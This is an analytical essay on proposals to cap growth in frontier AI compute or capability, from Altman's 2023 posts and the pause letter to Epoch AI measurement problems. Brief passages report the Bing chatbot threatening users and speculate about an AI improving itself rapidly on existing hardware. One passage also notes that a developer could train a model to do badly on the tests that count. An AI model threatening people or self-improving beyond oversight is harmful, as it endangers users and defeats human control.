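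Followers can close the gap in capability faster than the gap in compute because they copy the leaders. Denain and Wu say followers learn from publications and rumours, study how a rival's model behaves, and use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has reported that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments, but their three data points were too few to settle the question.

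If the agreement instead limited each developer to a multiple of its own past compute, which keeps the leader ahead, the leader would depend on how compute was measured. Suppose the baseline had been each company's largest run as of July 2025 and runs could double every year. OpenAI, with 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, could not have matched the size of xAI's Grok 4 until mid-2028. By then xAI could have trained a model eight times the size of Grok 4. If the baseline were all the computing capacity a company uses, OpenAI would lead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, nearly three times as many as xAI, now called SpaceXAI.

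A limit on total frontier compute removes the need to choose between these baselines, but somebody then has to divide the allowance among the companies. By the same estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. If the total is allowed to double, the five have another 6.1 million to share. A proportional split doubles every company's capacity and keeps their ranking the same. An equal split gives each about 1.2 million, which triples SpaceXAI's capacity and raises OpenAI's by 70%. OpenAI would have little reason to accept the equal split, and SpaceXAI little reason to accept the proportional one.

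Measuring compute would also be difficult. Only OpenAI has directly disclosed its capacity over several years, and it did so in electrical power. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million, because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between its AI lab and everything else. Developers outside the five would also want a share. Epoch AI thinks the leading labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

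### Unused allowance and the jump when a limit ends

Under the formula C₀ × g^t, the ceiling rises whether or not anyone reaches it, so a developer loses none of its allowance by waiting. If OpenAI had trained nothing larger than GPT-4.5 until September 2026, a limit that doubled each year would have allowed its next run to be about three and a half times as large. The limit would therefore control how large a run could be on a given date, but not how suddenly a company could reach that size.

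If a rule measured growth from each developer's previous run, a company that released a smaller model would reduce its own next allowance. OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-5, in August 2025, according to Epoch AI, and it was better at many useful tasks. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had a reason to train a large model as well, whether or not anybody needed it, to keep its allowance from shrinking.

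The bigger jump in training compute could come when the agreement ends. After three years under a limit of doubling each year, training runs would be about 16 times smaller than if they had kept growing fivefold a year (2.5³ ≈ 15.6). The chips for larger runs would already exist, which is known as a compute overhang. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, or about 36 over three years.

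One company could exceed a doubling limit with a single data center. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could perform over 20 GPT-4-scale runs every month. Three months at that rate is roughly 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, about nine times what a doubling limit would have permitted in December 2025. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027, when it could complete the largest run permitted by then in about four days. A real training run would not use a whole site so efficiently, but the margin is wide.

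Whitfill and colleagues estimate that time horizon grows as effective compute to the power of about 0.454. If so, the jump to a run 15.6 times as large would multiply time horizon by about 3.5, which is roughly a year of progress at the pace of 2019 to 2025. This matches the earlier result, because three years at two-thirds speed loses one year of progress. The developers could recover most of that year in the time it takes to train one model.

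Runs would probably not return to the trend so smoothly. Larger runs need new experiments, and Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5 at the scale of GPT-4.5 to a shortage of time and experimental compute. Extra research compute also brings diminishing returns, as in the square-root rule of *Agreements Have a Clock*. An agreement could also end gradually. If the yearly growth limit, g, rose from 2 to 10 instead of disappearing, runs would take about four years to return to the fivefold trend.

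### Why a limit on single runs became a weaker lever

In early 2023, it was reasonable to limit the size of the final training run because developers improved models mostly by making that run larger. If OpenAI had kept to its usual 100-fold increase per generation, GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A limit of fivefold growth per year, starting from GPT-4, would have allowed a run of that size in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, while a limit of doubling each year would not have allowed it until late 2028. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI actually trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5.

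Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of text. In post-training, developers improve it for particular tasks, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and computers adjust it according to a score. Until 2024, most developers of language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Researchers then found ways to make post-training much more productive, so a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

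Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. A company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million and $2 million. The final run would cost $22 million instead of $202 million, and the model would be just as good. The developer could then spend part of the difference on improving the model and still be well below its old total. Any growth limit on the size of a run, even one with g equal to 1, would have allowed this.

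A lab could get around a limit this way only temporarily. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute matches it after eight months, and any further growth noticeably enlarges the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI's next flagship model would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since described Astra as its largest-ever run, which suggests that the prediction was right.

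A limit on single training runs would not cover experiments or inference (running finished models). In 2025 OpenAI divided its total compute about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so a company can get better answers from a model after training by giving it more compute. The line between training and inference has also become harder to draw. OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant part in supervising the training, and an agreement would have to specify whether the compute used by those other models counts toward the limit.

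Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs may slow even without an agreement. Longer training has supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks this source could run out after 2027. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, half the growth rate of the largest runs. Whitfill and colleagues infer from OpenAI's spending forecasts that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In their projection, this slowdown alone means that the first model to succeed at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. A limit of threefold growth a year would have constrained xAI in 2025, but by then it might allow more growth than any developer could achieve.

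## February to April 2023: commentators, the pause letter and Altman's reply

Most early commentators on *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued about Altman's general plan, which was to keep building and releasing stronger models for now and be more careful later. The sentence on limiting compute growth drew wide attention about a month after publication, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, quoted it in an open letter calling for a pause.

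### An oil company that promises to change later

Scott Alexander opens his Astral Codex Ten essay with an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil says that preventing climate change is its core value, that it has listened to the leading environmentalists, and that it will do everything they ask once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist would be pleased at first, but would then wonder whether there is one easily noticed moment when the threat becomes real, whether that moment is still in the future, and whether the company will keep pumping oil until then. Alexander felt the same way about Altman's post. He thought it was very good but found no apology in it for what OpenAI had already done and no plan to stop doing it.

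The comparison best fits the two measures that Altman put off, review before training and the limit on compute growth, though if anything it overstates OpenAI's commitment to them. The imaginary ExxonMobil promises to act when the time comes, while Altman wrote only that a growth limit "may be important" by then. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Akash had shared the essay, a former climate activist who once organised a protest outside Exxon's offices said the comparison matched their experience.

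Alexander argued that even harmless chatbots speed up AI research and use up the time left to prepare. He was answering an objection he had raised himself. Each half degree of warming does harm, but AI may do little until it reaches some dangerous level, so a company could safely build chatbots until then. A year earlier, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043, which gave researchers twenty years to learn how to control it. By early 2023 they expected it in 2031, leaving eight years, though Alexander suspected they had overreacted.

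Alexander asked who would decide when OpenAI's Charter clause on helping a rival applied, and the same question arises for the growth limit. He wanted OpenAI to publish firmer plans stating what would trigger its promises and what it would then do, so that nobody could change the conditions later. The equivalent for ExxonMobil would be a legally binding promise to change course as soon as warming passes 1.5 degrees. For compute, OpenAI could have named the size of training run at which it would start negotiating a limit with its competitors. Alexander set himself a reminder to check in March 2024 whether anything had come of the idea.

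Even so, he advised people to thank OpenAI and hold it to its word. He wrote that the company had volunteered "things that look like commitments", some of which the public could enforce and others of which the courts perhaps could, and he called the post a commitment to move "from safety laggard to safety model". That is too generous to the sentence on compute, which commits OpenAI to nothing. The Charter does contain the words "we commit", but OpenAI had published it five years earlier. The post comes closest to new promises when it says that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential and would say more about audits later in 2023, and it is hard to see how a court could enforce either.

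Alexander also thought the paragraph might allude to ARC Evals, a new project to work out how to test AI systems for danger, which later became METR. This guess fits the audits well, and perhaps the review before training too. It doesn't explain the growth limit, because testing a finished model doesn't show how much compute the developer's rivals are using. Alexander also suggested, as "total guesswork", that Microsoft had released a rough version of GPT-4 as the Bing chatbot, that the chatbot's threats to users had embarrassed OpenAI, and that safety researchers had chosen that moment to approach the company.

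### Reasons to go fast now and slow down later

Altman had defended early releases as part of a gradual transition that gives society time to adapt. Alexander argued that a company that really wanted this would release one system, wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. OpenAI was instead releasing new systems every few months, so he tried to reconstruct its possible reasons. He drew on debates he had heard elsewhere and had not asked anyone at OpenAI.

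One possible reason is the race. If the careful developers are two years ahead of the careless ones, they can use up that lead only once, by slowing down while the others catch up. Slowing down in 2023 would give researchers two more years to study how to stop chatbots from using offensive language, whereas slowing down just before dangerous systems appear would give them two more years to study the systems that matter. By this reasoning, the careful developers should save their lead and keep going at full speed.

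This is a good reason for a company not to slow down alone, but a weaker reason to put off an agreement, because developers that slow down together don't lose ground to one another. The race argument would count against an early agreement only if a serious competitor stayed outside it. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten expected that to happen. One thought that nobody else would slow down if OpenAI did, and that rules in the United States would not affect other countries, so at least one developer that cared about safety should stay in the race.

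The other two reasons Alexander reconstructed have more to do with compute and politics. He imagined one AI a little smarter than any human and another vastly smarter. He wanted as much time as possible between them so that researchers could study the first and perhaps even get its help. If researchers had already found most of the good training methods, the second AI would need much bigger computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. If many methods remained undiscovered, the first AI might find them itself and improve quickly on its existing hardware. He also thought that a frightening incident might alarm governments and make a truce between companies easier, and that it would be better for this to happen five years before the most dangerous systems than five months before.

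These arguments suggest a reason, missing from the February post, why a limit on compute growth might be more useful later. As long as developers can use better methods in place of more compute, the limit only partly slows progress. Once most of the methods are known, developers have little besides compute to improve with. An incident could also create the political will for an agreement. However, Alexander did not apply his arguments to the growth limit, and Altman gave no such reasons for waiting.

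Alexander was sceptical of all of them. Leads in AI had not lasted. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within a few months, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E. The safety researchers he talked to already had enough work to do on existing models. One said that the case for speed had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. The plan would also work only if companies that were racing in 2023 behaved responsibly when the stakes were higher, and gave up lucrative products to use their lead for safety. That last objection is the most damaging to the growth limit, because developers will find a limit hardest to accept when more compute is worth the most to them.

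### What Soares told Altman about the draft

Altman had shown Nate Soares a draft of the post before publishing it. Soares later published his comments alongside the draft and final wording, and added blunter versions because he felt his original comments had made his disagreements sound minor.

He agreed with much of what Altman wrote. He answered the sentence about treating the risks as existential with "hooray", and thought it was "really cool" that OpenAI had a Charter clause on helping rivals. He welcomed OpenAI's statement that it was becoming more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI, but added that it needed to do so faster and more thoroughly. In his blunter comments he wrote that OpenAI did not look on track to live up to the post's "admirable phrases" and was "on track to get everyone killed".

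Soares mainly disagreed with Altman about how to slow down. He replied that Altman's passage on a slower takeoff and on slowing down at critical junctures sounded nice in principle, but that the only plan he had heard was to keep deploying systems and hope to learn something. He didn't expect that to do much to slow or smooth a "foom", his word for a very fast takeoff. If the danger comes from AI that suddenly starts to improve itself, years of releasing weaker models might do little to prevent it. Altman left the passage unchanged.

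A limit on compute growth is at least a different method, since it would restrict what developers build and not just how they release it. Soares might have welcomed it or thought it too weak, but he did not comment on it. He reproduced only the passages he had commented on, some of them redacted at Altman's request, and the sentence on compute is not among them. His post therefore does not show whether that sentence was already in the draft.

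Some of Altman's other revisions do look like responses to criticism. In the draft, he wrote that developers often have to advance safety and capabilities together. Soares objected that capabilities had always been far ahead of safety, and that even if capabilities work stopped immediately, researchers would still have many years of safety work to catch up on. In the final version, Altman added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needed to increase. The draft also claimed that continuous deployment would "avoid" situations with only one chance to get things right, and Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize". Soares's overall impression was that Altman had made room for more views without changing his mind on the important questions.

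### Critics who rejected the premise

Other readers thought the discussion of AGI was misguided. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, criticized the post on Twitter as "gross" from the start, because OpenAI's leaders believed they were really building AGI and were in a position to decide what benefits humanity. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, agreed with her and saw "delusions of grandeur", according to VentureBeat's *Am I the only one who found Open AI's latest blog post*. The VentureBeat columnist compared Altman to a would-be biblical prophet and rewrote parts of the post in the style of the Book of Isaiah, but not the sentence on compute.

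In Futurism's *Experts Slam OpenAI's Meaningless New Promises About AGI*, Bender did not accept that OpenAI's systems were a step towards AGI. She thought that talk of regulating future AGI distracted from harm that people were already suffering, such as loss of privacy, theft of creative work and biased output. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, called the term AGI a "sci-fi marketing ploy" and said there would be no magic moment when AI became AGI. In *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet*, Bashir (2023) argued on technical grounds that the models behind ChatGPT had fundamental limitations, and suggested giving up the term AGI and saying plainly what one means.

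The lack of any magic moment is a problem for a promise to act "at some point". But a limit on compute growth doesn't require anyone to agree on what AGI is, because a company can count the operations in a training run whether or not it believes the result is a step towards superhuman machines. This makes the limit one of the few ideas in the post that a sceptic about AGI could support. In 2020 Bender had co-written a paper, published in 2021, that warned against a rush to ever larger language models, partly because of the energy they use. She did not discuss the post's sentence about compute in the remarks that Futurism and VentureBeat reported.

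Some readers also doubted Altman's motives. Alexander cites the writer Brian Chau, who suggested that a company can sound both modest and exciting by calling itself dangerous, while calling itself exciting would be obvious advertising. Alexander wasn't sure this was too cynical, though he noted that OpenAI had talked about safety since its founding.

### "That point is now"

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it within a year (Aguirre 2024, *The Pause Letter*). The early signatories included Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations.

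"Pause Giant AI Experiments" quoted Altman's sentence on review and compute growth in full, attributed it to OpenAI, and added: "We agree. That point is now." It therefore called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.

| | Altman's growth limit, February | The pause letter, March |
|---|---|---|
| Who would act | the most advanced developers, by agreement | all AI labs, or governments if the labs did not act quickly |
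| What they would restrict | growth in compute used for new models | training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| When it would start | "at some point" | immediately |
| How long it would last | no period given | at least six months |
| How anyone would check | not mentioned | the pause should be verifiable, but no method given |

The call for a pause doesn't follow from the growth limit alone. A developer that accepts such a limit can start a larger training run at once if the increase is within the limit. A pause allows no growth for a time, which Altman had not suggested, and doesn't limit growth afterwards. Altman had also written only that a limit "may" be important, and the institute agreed with him as though he had said that it would be.

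The institute had a better argument in the other half of Altman's sentence, where he wrote that it might become important to get independent review before training future systems. If that time had already come, developers should not start larger runs until somebody could review them. In March 2023 there were no agreed standards or established reviewers, so they would have had to halt. The institute next asked labs and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would then audit. This supports reading the six months as time to set up the review, although the institute admitted that its proposals would take longer.

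The six-month pause would have been more abrupt than the measure Altman described, but a growth limit that lasted several years could easily have been more restrictive. Suppose that training compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, and that developers returned to that rate after the pause without catching up. They would have ended up six months behind the trend. A limit that let compute double each year would have caused the same delay after about ten and a half months, and a threefold limit after about nineteen. After that, the growth limit would have delayed them more than the pause.

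Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted that the letter neither defined "powerful" nor gave a method for verifying a pause. The institute partly addressed the first gap on 31 March in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which explained that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the system is, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Altman's proposal also concerned compute, but it would have limited growth instead of setting a fixed threshold. A threshold at GPT-4's level would have been awkward to use because OpenAI, the company the pause chiefly affected, had not published GPT-4's compute and was the only one that could have said where the threshold was.

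The institute also argued that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Its claim that six months was too short for other countries to catch up was less convincing. Developers with models weaker than GPT-4 could have kept training throughout the pause, and Alexander had just described rivals who matched OpenAI's models within a few months, so a developer that followed the letter might have lost much of its lead.

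Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, called the moratorium a terrible idea, partly because AI was already helping people in education and health care, and because only governments could enforce it. He thought governments would set a terrible precedent by pausing technology they did not understand. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the letter would help the companies it was meant to restrain. He saw the danger in existing models such as GPT-4, which companies were connecting to the internet and whose mistakes could hurt people or cost them money. Bender objected that the risks had never been about "too powerful" AI. In *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, she and her co-host discussed the letter as "criti-hype", criticism that repeats the industry's claims about how powerful its products are.

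Press coverage spread Altman's sentence much further than the February post had, though not every outlet printed it. Inquirer's *Elon Musk Open Letter Urges Pause On AI* reproduced it, and a report whose successive versions are on News Sniffer presented Altman as a source the institute cited to justify its demand. Kahn left the sentence out, and Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) instead quoted Altman's line about treating the risks as existential. Readers of the first two reports saw the growth limit alongside a call to stop training, so they could easily take Altman's sentence for an early endorsement of a pause.

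### Altman's reply

Altman replied on 13 April, by video at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He agreed with parts of the letter but said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023). He said an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, which it was not doing and would not do "for some time". According to The Decoder (2023), he added that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised important safety issues, and that the letter left these out entirely.

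The word "where" leaves open the possibility that a pause would be right somewhere, but Altman did not say where, and he did not address the claim that his "point" had arrived. If OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 soon, a six-month halt would have set it back less than the public argument suggested, and it could have offered to wait while others joined. Instead, he described what the company was doing at the time, which left it free to start a larger run whenever it chose.

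Altman had a point about the work on top of GPT-4. Gizmodo pointed to a plug-in, released in late March, that let the model browse the web, and argued that OpenAI could make its technology more capable without releasing anything called GPT-5. Gizmodo meant this as a criticism of Altman's assurance about GPT-5, but it is also close to Narayanan's complaint about the letter. Altman's own February sentence has the same gap, because a limit on compute "used for creating new models" would not cover a new tool for an old model. He had also been no more specific about his limit than the institute was about its pause.

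In May, Altman signed a much shorter statement from another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, observed that the 22-word statement had hardly more nuance than the earlier letter but didn't mention a pause. He thought the lack of detail was a large part of its appeal to company leaders, because it didn't commit them to anything that could limit their future options. That is a little unfair to Altman, since a statement that proposes no measure doesn't need technical detail.

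## May 2023: a yearly limit on the growth of capability

Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* on 22 May 2023, less than six weeks after Altman answered the pause letter. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and be as productive as one of the largest corporations of 2023. They listed three things the world would need before building anything stronger: coordination among the leading developers, an international authority, and a technical way to make a superintelligence safe, which they called an open research question. The growth limit was part of their proposal for coordination.

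They wrote that the leading developers needed "some degree of coordination" to keep the systems safe and help society absorb them, and gave two examples of the many ways to arrange it. Major governments could set up a project that many of the existing developers would join. Alternatively, "we could collectively agree", with the backing of a new organisation, that AI capability at the frontier would grow by no more than "a certain rate per year".

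The growth limit was one of two options. The other was a joint project, whose managers could decide how fast to go without comparing their progress with a competitor's. They would still have to worry about outsiders, since only "many" developers would join. Altman and colleagues did not say that such a project would move slowly. Under an agreement, the companies would stay separate, and each would want proof that the others were complying. Six days earlier, Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that a small number of leading companies was easier to monitor, but that consumers needed enough of them to have a choice (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). An agreement would preserve that choice, which a joint project might reduce.

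### What changed between February and May

| | February 2023 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | compute used for creating new models | AI capability at the frontier |
| Period | none | one year |
| Parties | "the most advanced efforts" | "we", apparently the leading developers |
| Backing | none | a new international organisation |
| Hedge | "at some point, it may be important" | coordination is needed; a growth limit is one way to do it |
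| Number | none | none ("a certain rate") |

The May version is firmer than February's. It sets a yearly limit, gives somebody the job of enforcing it, and states its purpose, whereas in February Altman had not said what the limit on compute was for. The words "at the frontier" also suggest one ceiling for all developers, not a separate allowance for each company based on its own past models. On that reading, a company with weaker models could improve as quickly as it liked until it reached the ceiling.

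Altman and colleagues were sure that developers needed to coordinate, but they said only that a growth limit "could" be the means. A government that set up a joint project instead would have followed their advice equally well. They also dropped the February suggestion of independent review before training, at least as a separate step.

Changing the limit from compute to capability made it much harder to measure. Compute is measured in operations, which a developer can count while a model is training, but capability has no agreed unit. Altman and colleagues did not mention the change or explain it.

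The best clue is Altman's answer at the Senate hearing, when Senator Jon Ossoff asked him how a law should define the systems it regulates. Altman said the easiest way would be a compute threshold, which lawmakers would have to lower as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred capability thresholds, which he thought were harder to define but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested a model that could manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, or one that could help create novel biological agents.

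Altman was talking about which models should need a licence, and his reasoning applies only partly to a growth limit. Capability is closer than compute to what people fear. But a licensing official only has to decide whether a model can do a certain thing, such as help someone make a new pathogen. An official enforcing a growth limit has to decide how much more capable this year's best model is than last year's, and a list of dangerous abilities does not give that figure.

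### An agency modelled on the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries do not divert material from civilian use to weapons. Altman and colleagues expected that the world would "eventually" need something similar for superintelligence. Any developer above a certain threshold of capability, or resources such as compute, would come under an international authority. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a system, and set how securely they had to keep it.

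Some of these powers would help to enforce a growth limit. Inspectors could test how far a new model had advanced the frontier, and the authority could keep it from customers if the advance was too large. But nothing on the list would let the authority stop a training run or decide how large the next one could be, so it would be better at limiting the models that companies sell than those they build. The three founders did not make clear whether "degrees of deployment" covers use inside the company. If it does not, a company could still use an unreleased model to help design its successor.

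They thought tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" and gave some hope that the idea was workable. The IAEA is a useful model here because chips, like uranium, are physical things that inspectors can count. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how inspectors at a declared data centre might match chips to unique identifiers, check that the site uses only approved types and stays below a limit on total computing speed, and read the records of large training runs. Inspectors could also stay at a site permanently, or monitor the factories that make the chips. The paper cites as a precedent a treaty under which inspectors counted particular pieces of hardware in a small number of highly structured inspections. From such a count, the authority would learn which developers were large enough to need attention, but not how capable their models were.

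Altman and colleagues suggested introducing the agency's rules in steps. Companies could voluntarily adopt some of what it might one day require, and individual countries could then make those measures law. Audits and security standards suit this order because a company can adopt them alone at a tolerable cost. But rivals would overtake a company that slowed down alone, so the growth limit would probably have to wait until the agency existed.

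Altman and colleagues wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, and warned against applying the same standards to technology far below that threshold. They considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. The proposed rules would therefore not have applied to ChatGPT or GPT-4.

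At the hearing, Altman had likewise said that regulatory pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, not on start-ups or open-source projects. Gary Marcus, who testified beside him, warned that rules only large companies can afford to follow would keep small ones out. The exemption partly addresses this concern. But it would need regular revision, because a model of any given capability gets cheaper to train each year, so more small developers would cross a fixed threshold.

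The IAEA was a little unfortunate as a model for the agency. Six days before the post, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had said that one can think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and had named the IAEA as an example. He told the witnesses that their companies would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked enough money and scientific expertise. An agency that had to judge the growth of capability would need a great deal of that expertise.

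### How much is a year's growth?

In May 2023, the founders had no general measure of AI capability. Epoch AI has since built one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale. A model scores higher if it does well on harder benchmarks. According to a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the institute chose the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, would score 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, would score 150. By convention, one point is a twentieth of the difference in capability between those two models.

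Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Suppose that in April 2024 the leading developers had agreed to stay at the earlier pace. The best model at that time was a version of GPT-4 Turbo, at 127.3 points. The ceiling would have reached GPT-5's level after

(150 − 127.3) / 8 ≈ 2.8 years

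or in early 2027. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the agreement would have delayed it by about a year and a half.

February's limit on compute would not have delayed GPT-5. Epoch AI's rough estimate of its training compute, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is below even a ceiling that doubles every year from GPT-4's level. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, is a clearer example. It used about a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scored 13.5 points higher, which is more than a year and a half of growth at 8 points a year. Such cases are the best argument for the change that Altman and colleagues made, because a limit on capability covers better methods as well as larger runs.

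But the result depends on the limit's starting date. The frontier rose by only about 1.5 points in the thirteen months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. If the ceiling had started at GPT-4's score and risen by 8 points a year whether or not anybody reached it, it would have moved further above the frontier during those months. The first model to break the limit would then have been o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from December 2024, and GPT-5 would have become legal in March 2026, almost a year earlier than in the first calculation.

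The scores are also uncertain. The confidence interval for the GPT-4 Turbo score runs from about 117 to 130, a gap larger than a year and a half of permitted growth. A developer accused of exceeding the limit could argue that the baseline had been too low, and nobody could disprove the claim. The two growth rates are somewhat better known. Epoch AI gives ranges of 6 to 11 points a year before the change and 13 to 18 after it, but the change could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024.

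The delay would have been different under another measure of capability. Epoch AI lists METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, as 8.6 minutes for the best model available in April 2024 and 137 minutes for GPT-5, which is four doublings. If developers had agreed to at most one doubling every seven months, METR's trend for 2019 to 2025, GPT-5 would have been allowed in August 2026, about half a year sooner than under the index. The interval around GPT-5's figure, from 67 to 271 minutes, is two doublings wide.

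By a third yardstick, a limit set at the earlier pace of progress might have caused almost no delay. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures of capability it examined. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line, with no change of pace, fitted those results best. Epoch AI cautions that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. It also points out that the other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can therefore train models intensively. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

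A company in the agreement would argue for the measure that favoured it. One strong at mathematics, for example, would want the agency to measure something else. Other possible measures include perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

### Whether capability has a unit at all

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the measurement of AI, argues that choosing a better test would not be enough to solve the problem. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but measuring how much better requires a scale whose steps all represent the same amount, as degrees Celsius do. Epoch AI's index gets its equal steps by assuming a shape for the curve that relates a model's ability to its score, and the essay questions whether that shape is the same for every benchmark.

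Time horizons lead to odd conclusions when taken as a direct measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than all progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. According to the essay, this is absurd. It suggests that the logarithm of the time horizon is a more sensible measure, and that measure looks much like the index.

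This matters more for a growth limit than for a licence threshold, because an agency limiting growth needs to know how much capability has increased, not just whether a model is above or below a line. It also has to decide whether "a certain rate per year" means points or percentages. A percentage would be meaningless on Epoch AI's index, because the index's zero is arbitrary. According to the essay, GPT-5 first scored 2.7 on the index and now scores 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale.

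The essay also offers a different explanation for the 2024 speed-up. Benchmarks released since the start of that year separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that the newest models are good at. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the tests. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive. If the explanation is right, though, an agency could order companies to slow down because researchers had written new tests.

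An agreement is still possible. Central banks target inflation even though statisticians have to choose which goods to count, and developers could similarly adopt an imperfect index and stick to it. The important difference is that a developer controls the model being measured. If it knew which tests counted, it could train the model to do badly on them or concentrate on abilities that the index left out.

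### Capability is known only after training

A developer can check a planned training run against a compute limit by adding up the operations, but under a capability limit it has to predict how capable the model will be, and it finds out whether it was wrong when it tests the model. If the model is over the ceiling, the developer could withhold it until the ceiling has risen far enough, or release a weakened version. It could also test unfinished versions during training and stop when one gets too close to the ceiling. In the example above, OpenAI would have had to withhold GPT-5 for a year and a half after paying to train it, though it could still have used the model itself.

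The risk of such a loss might usefully lead a cautious company to aim below the ceiling. But surprises are likely when new methods appear. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a sudden jump in performance and a rate of improvement two to three times as fast as before. Nobody could have predicted the size of the jump from the size of the training run.

An agency would also have to test models that a company had not released. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, mention checking that capability is "moving slowly" as one reason countries might want to evaluate each other's models. They see three difficulties: inspectors must be sure they have the right model, the tests must not reveal either side's secrets, and the tests must measure what matters. Special hardware can help with the first two by running only code both sides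 have approved, although existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government. Scher and Thiergart are less hopeful about the third, because researchers have only begun to work out how to evaluate models well.

Published benchmark scores could at least provide a warning. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. That is quick enough to be useful, but the warning would come after the models were built, and the method can't detect progress in models that companies keep private.

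### Would a growth limit need global surveillance?

Altman and colleagues thought that stopping superintelligence would need "something like a global surveillance regime", partly because it was getting cheaper to build and the number of developers was growing. Both trends would also make a growth limit harder to enforce, but Altman and colleagues did not discuss whether an agency could enforce one with less surveillance.

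If governments froze the frontier at one level of capability, the number of training runs at that level that the world's chips could perform would still grow about 20-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that methods improve about sixfold a year. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and 6 × 3.3 is about 20.

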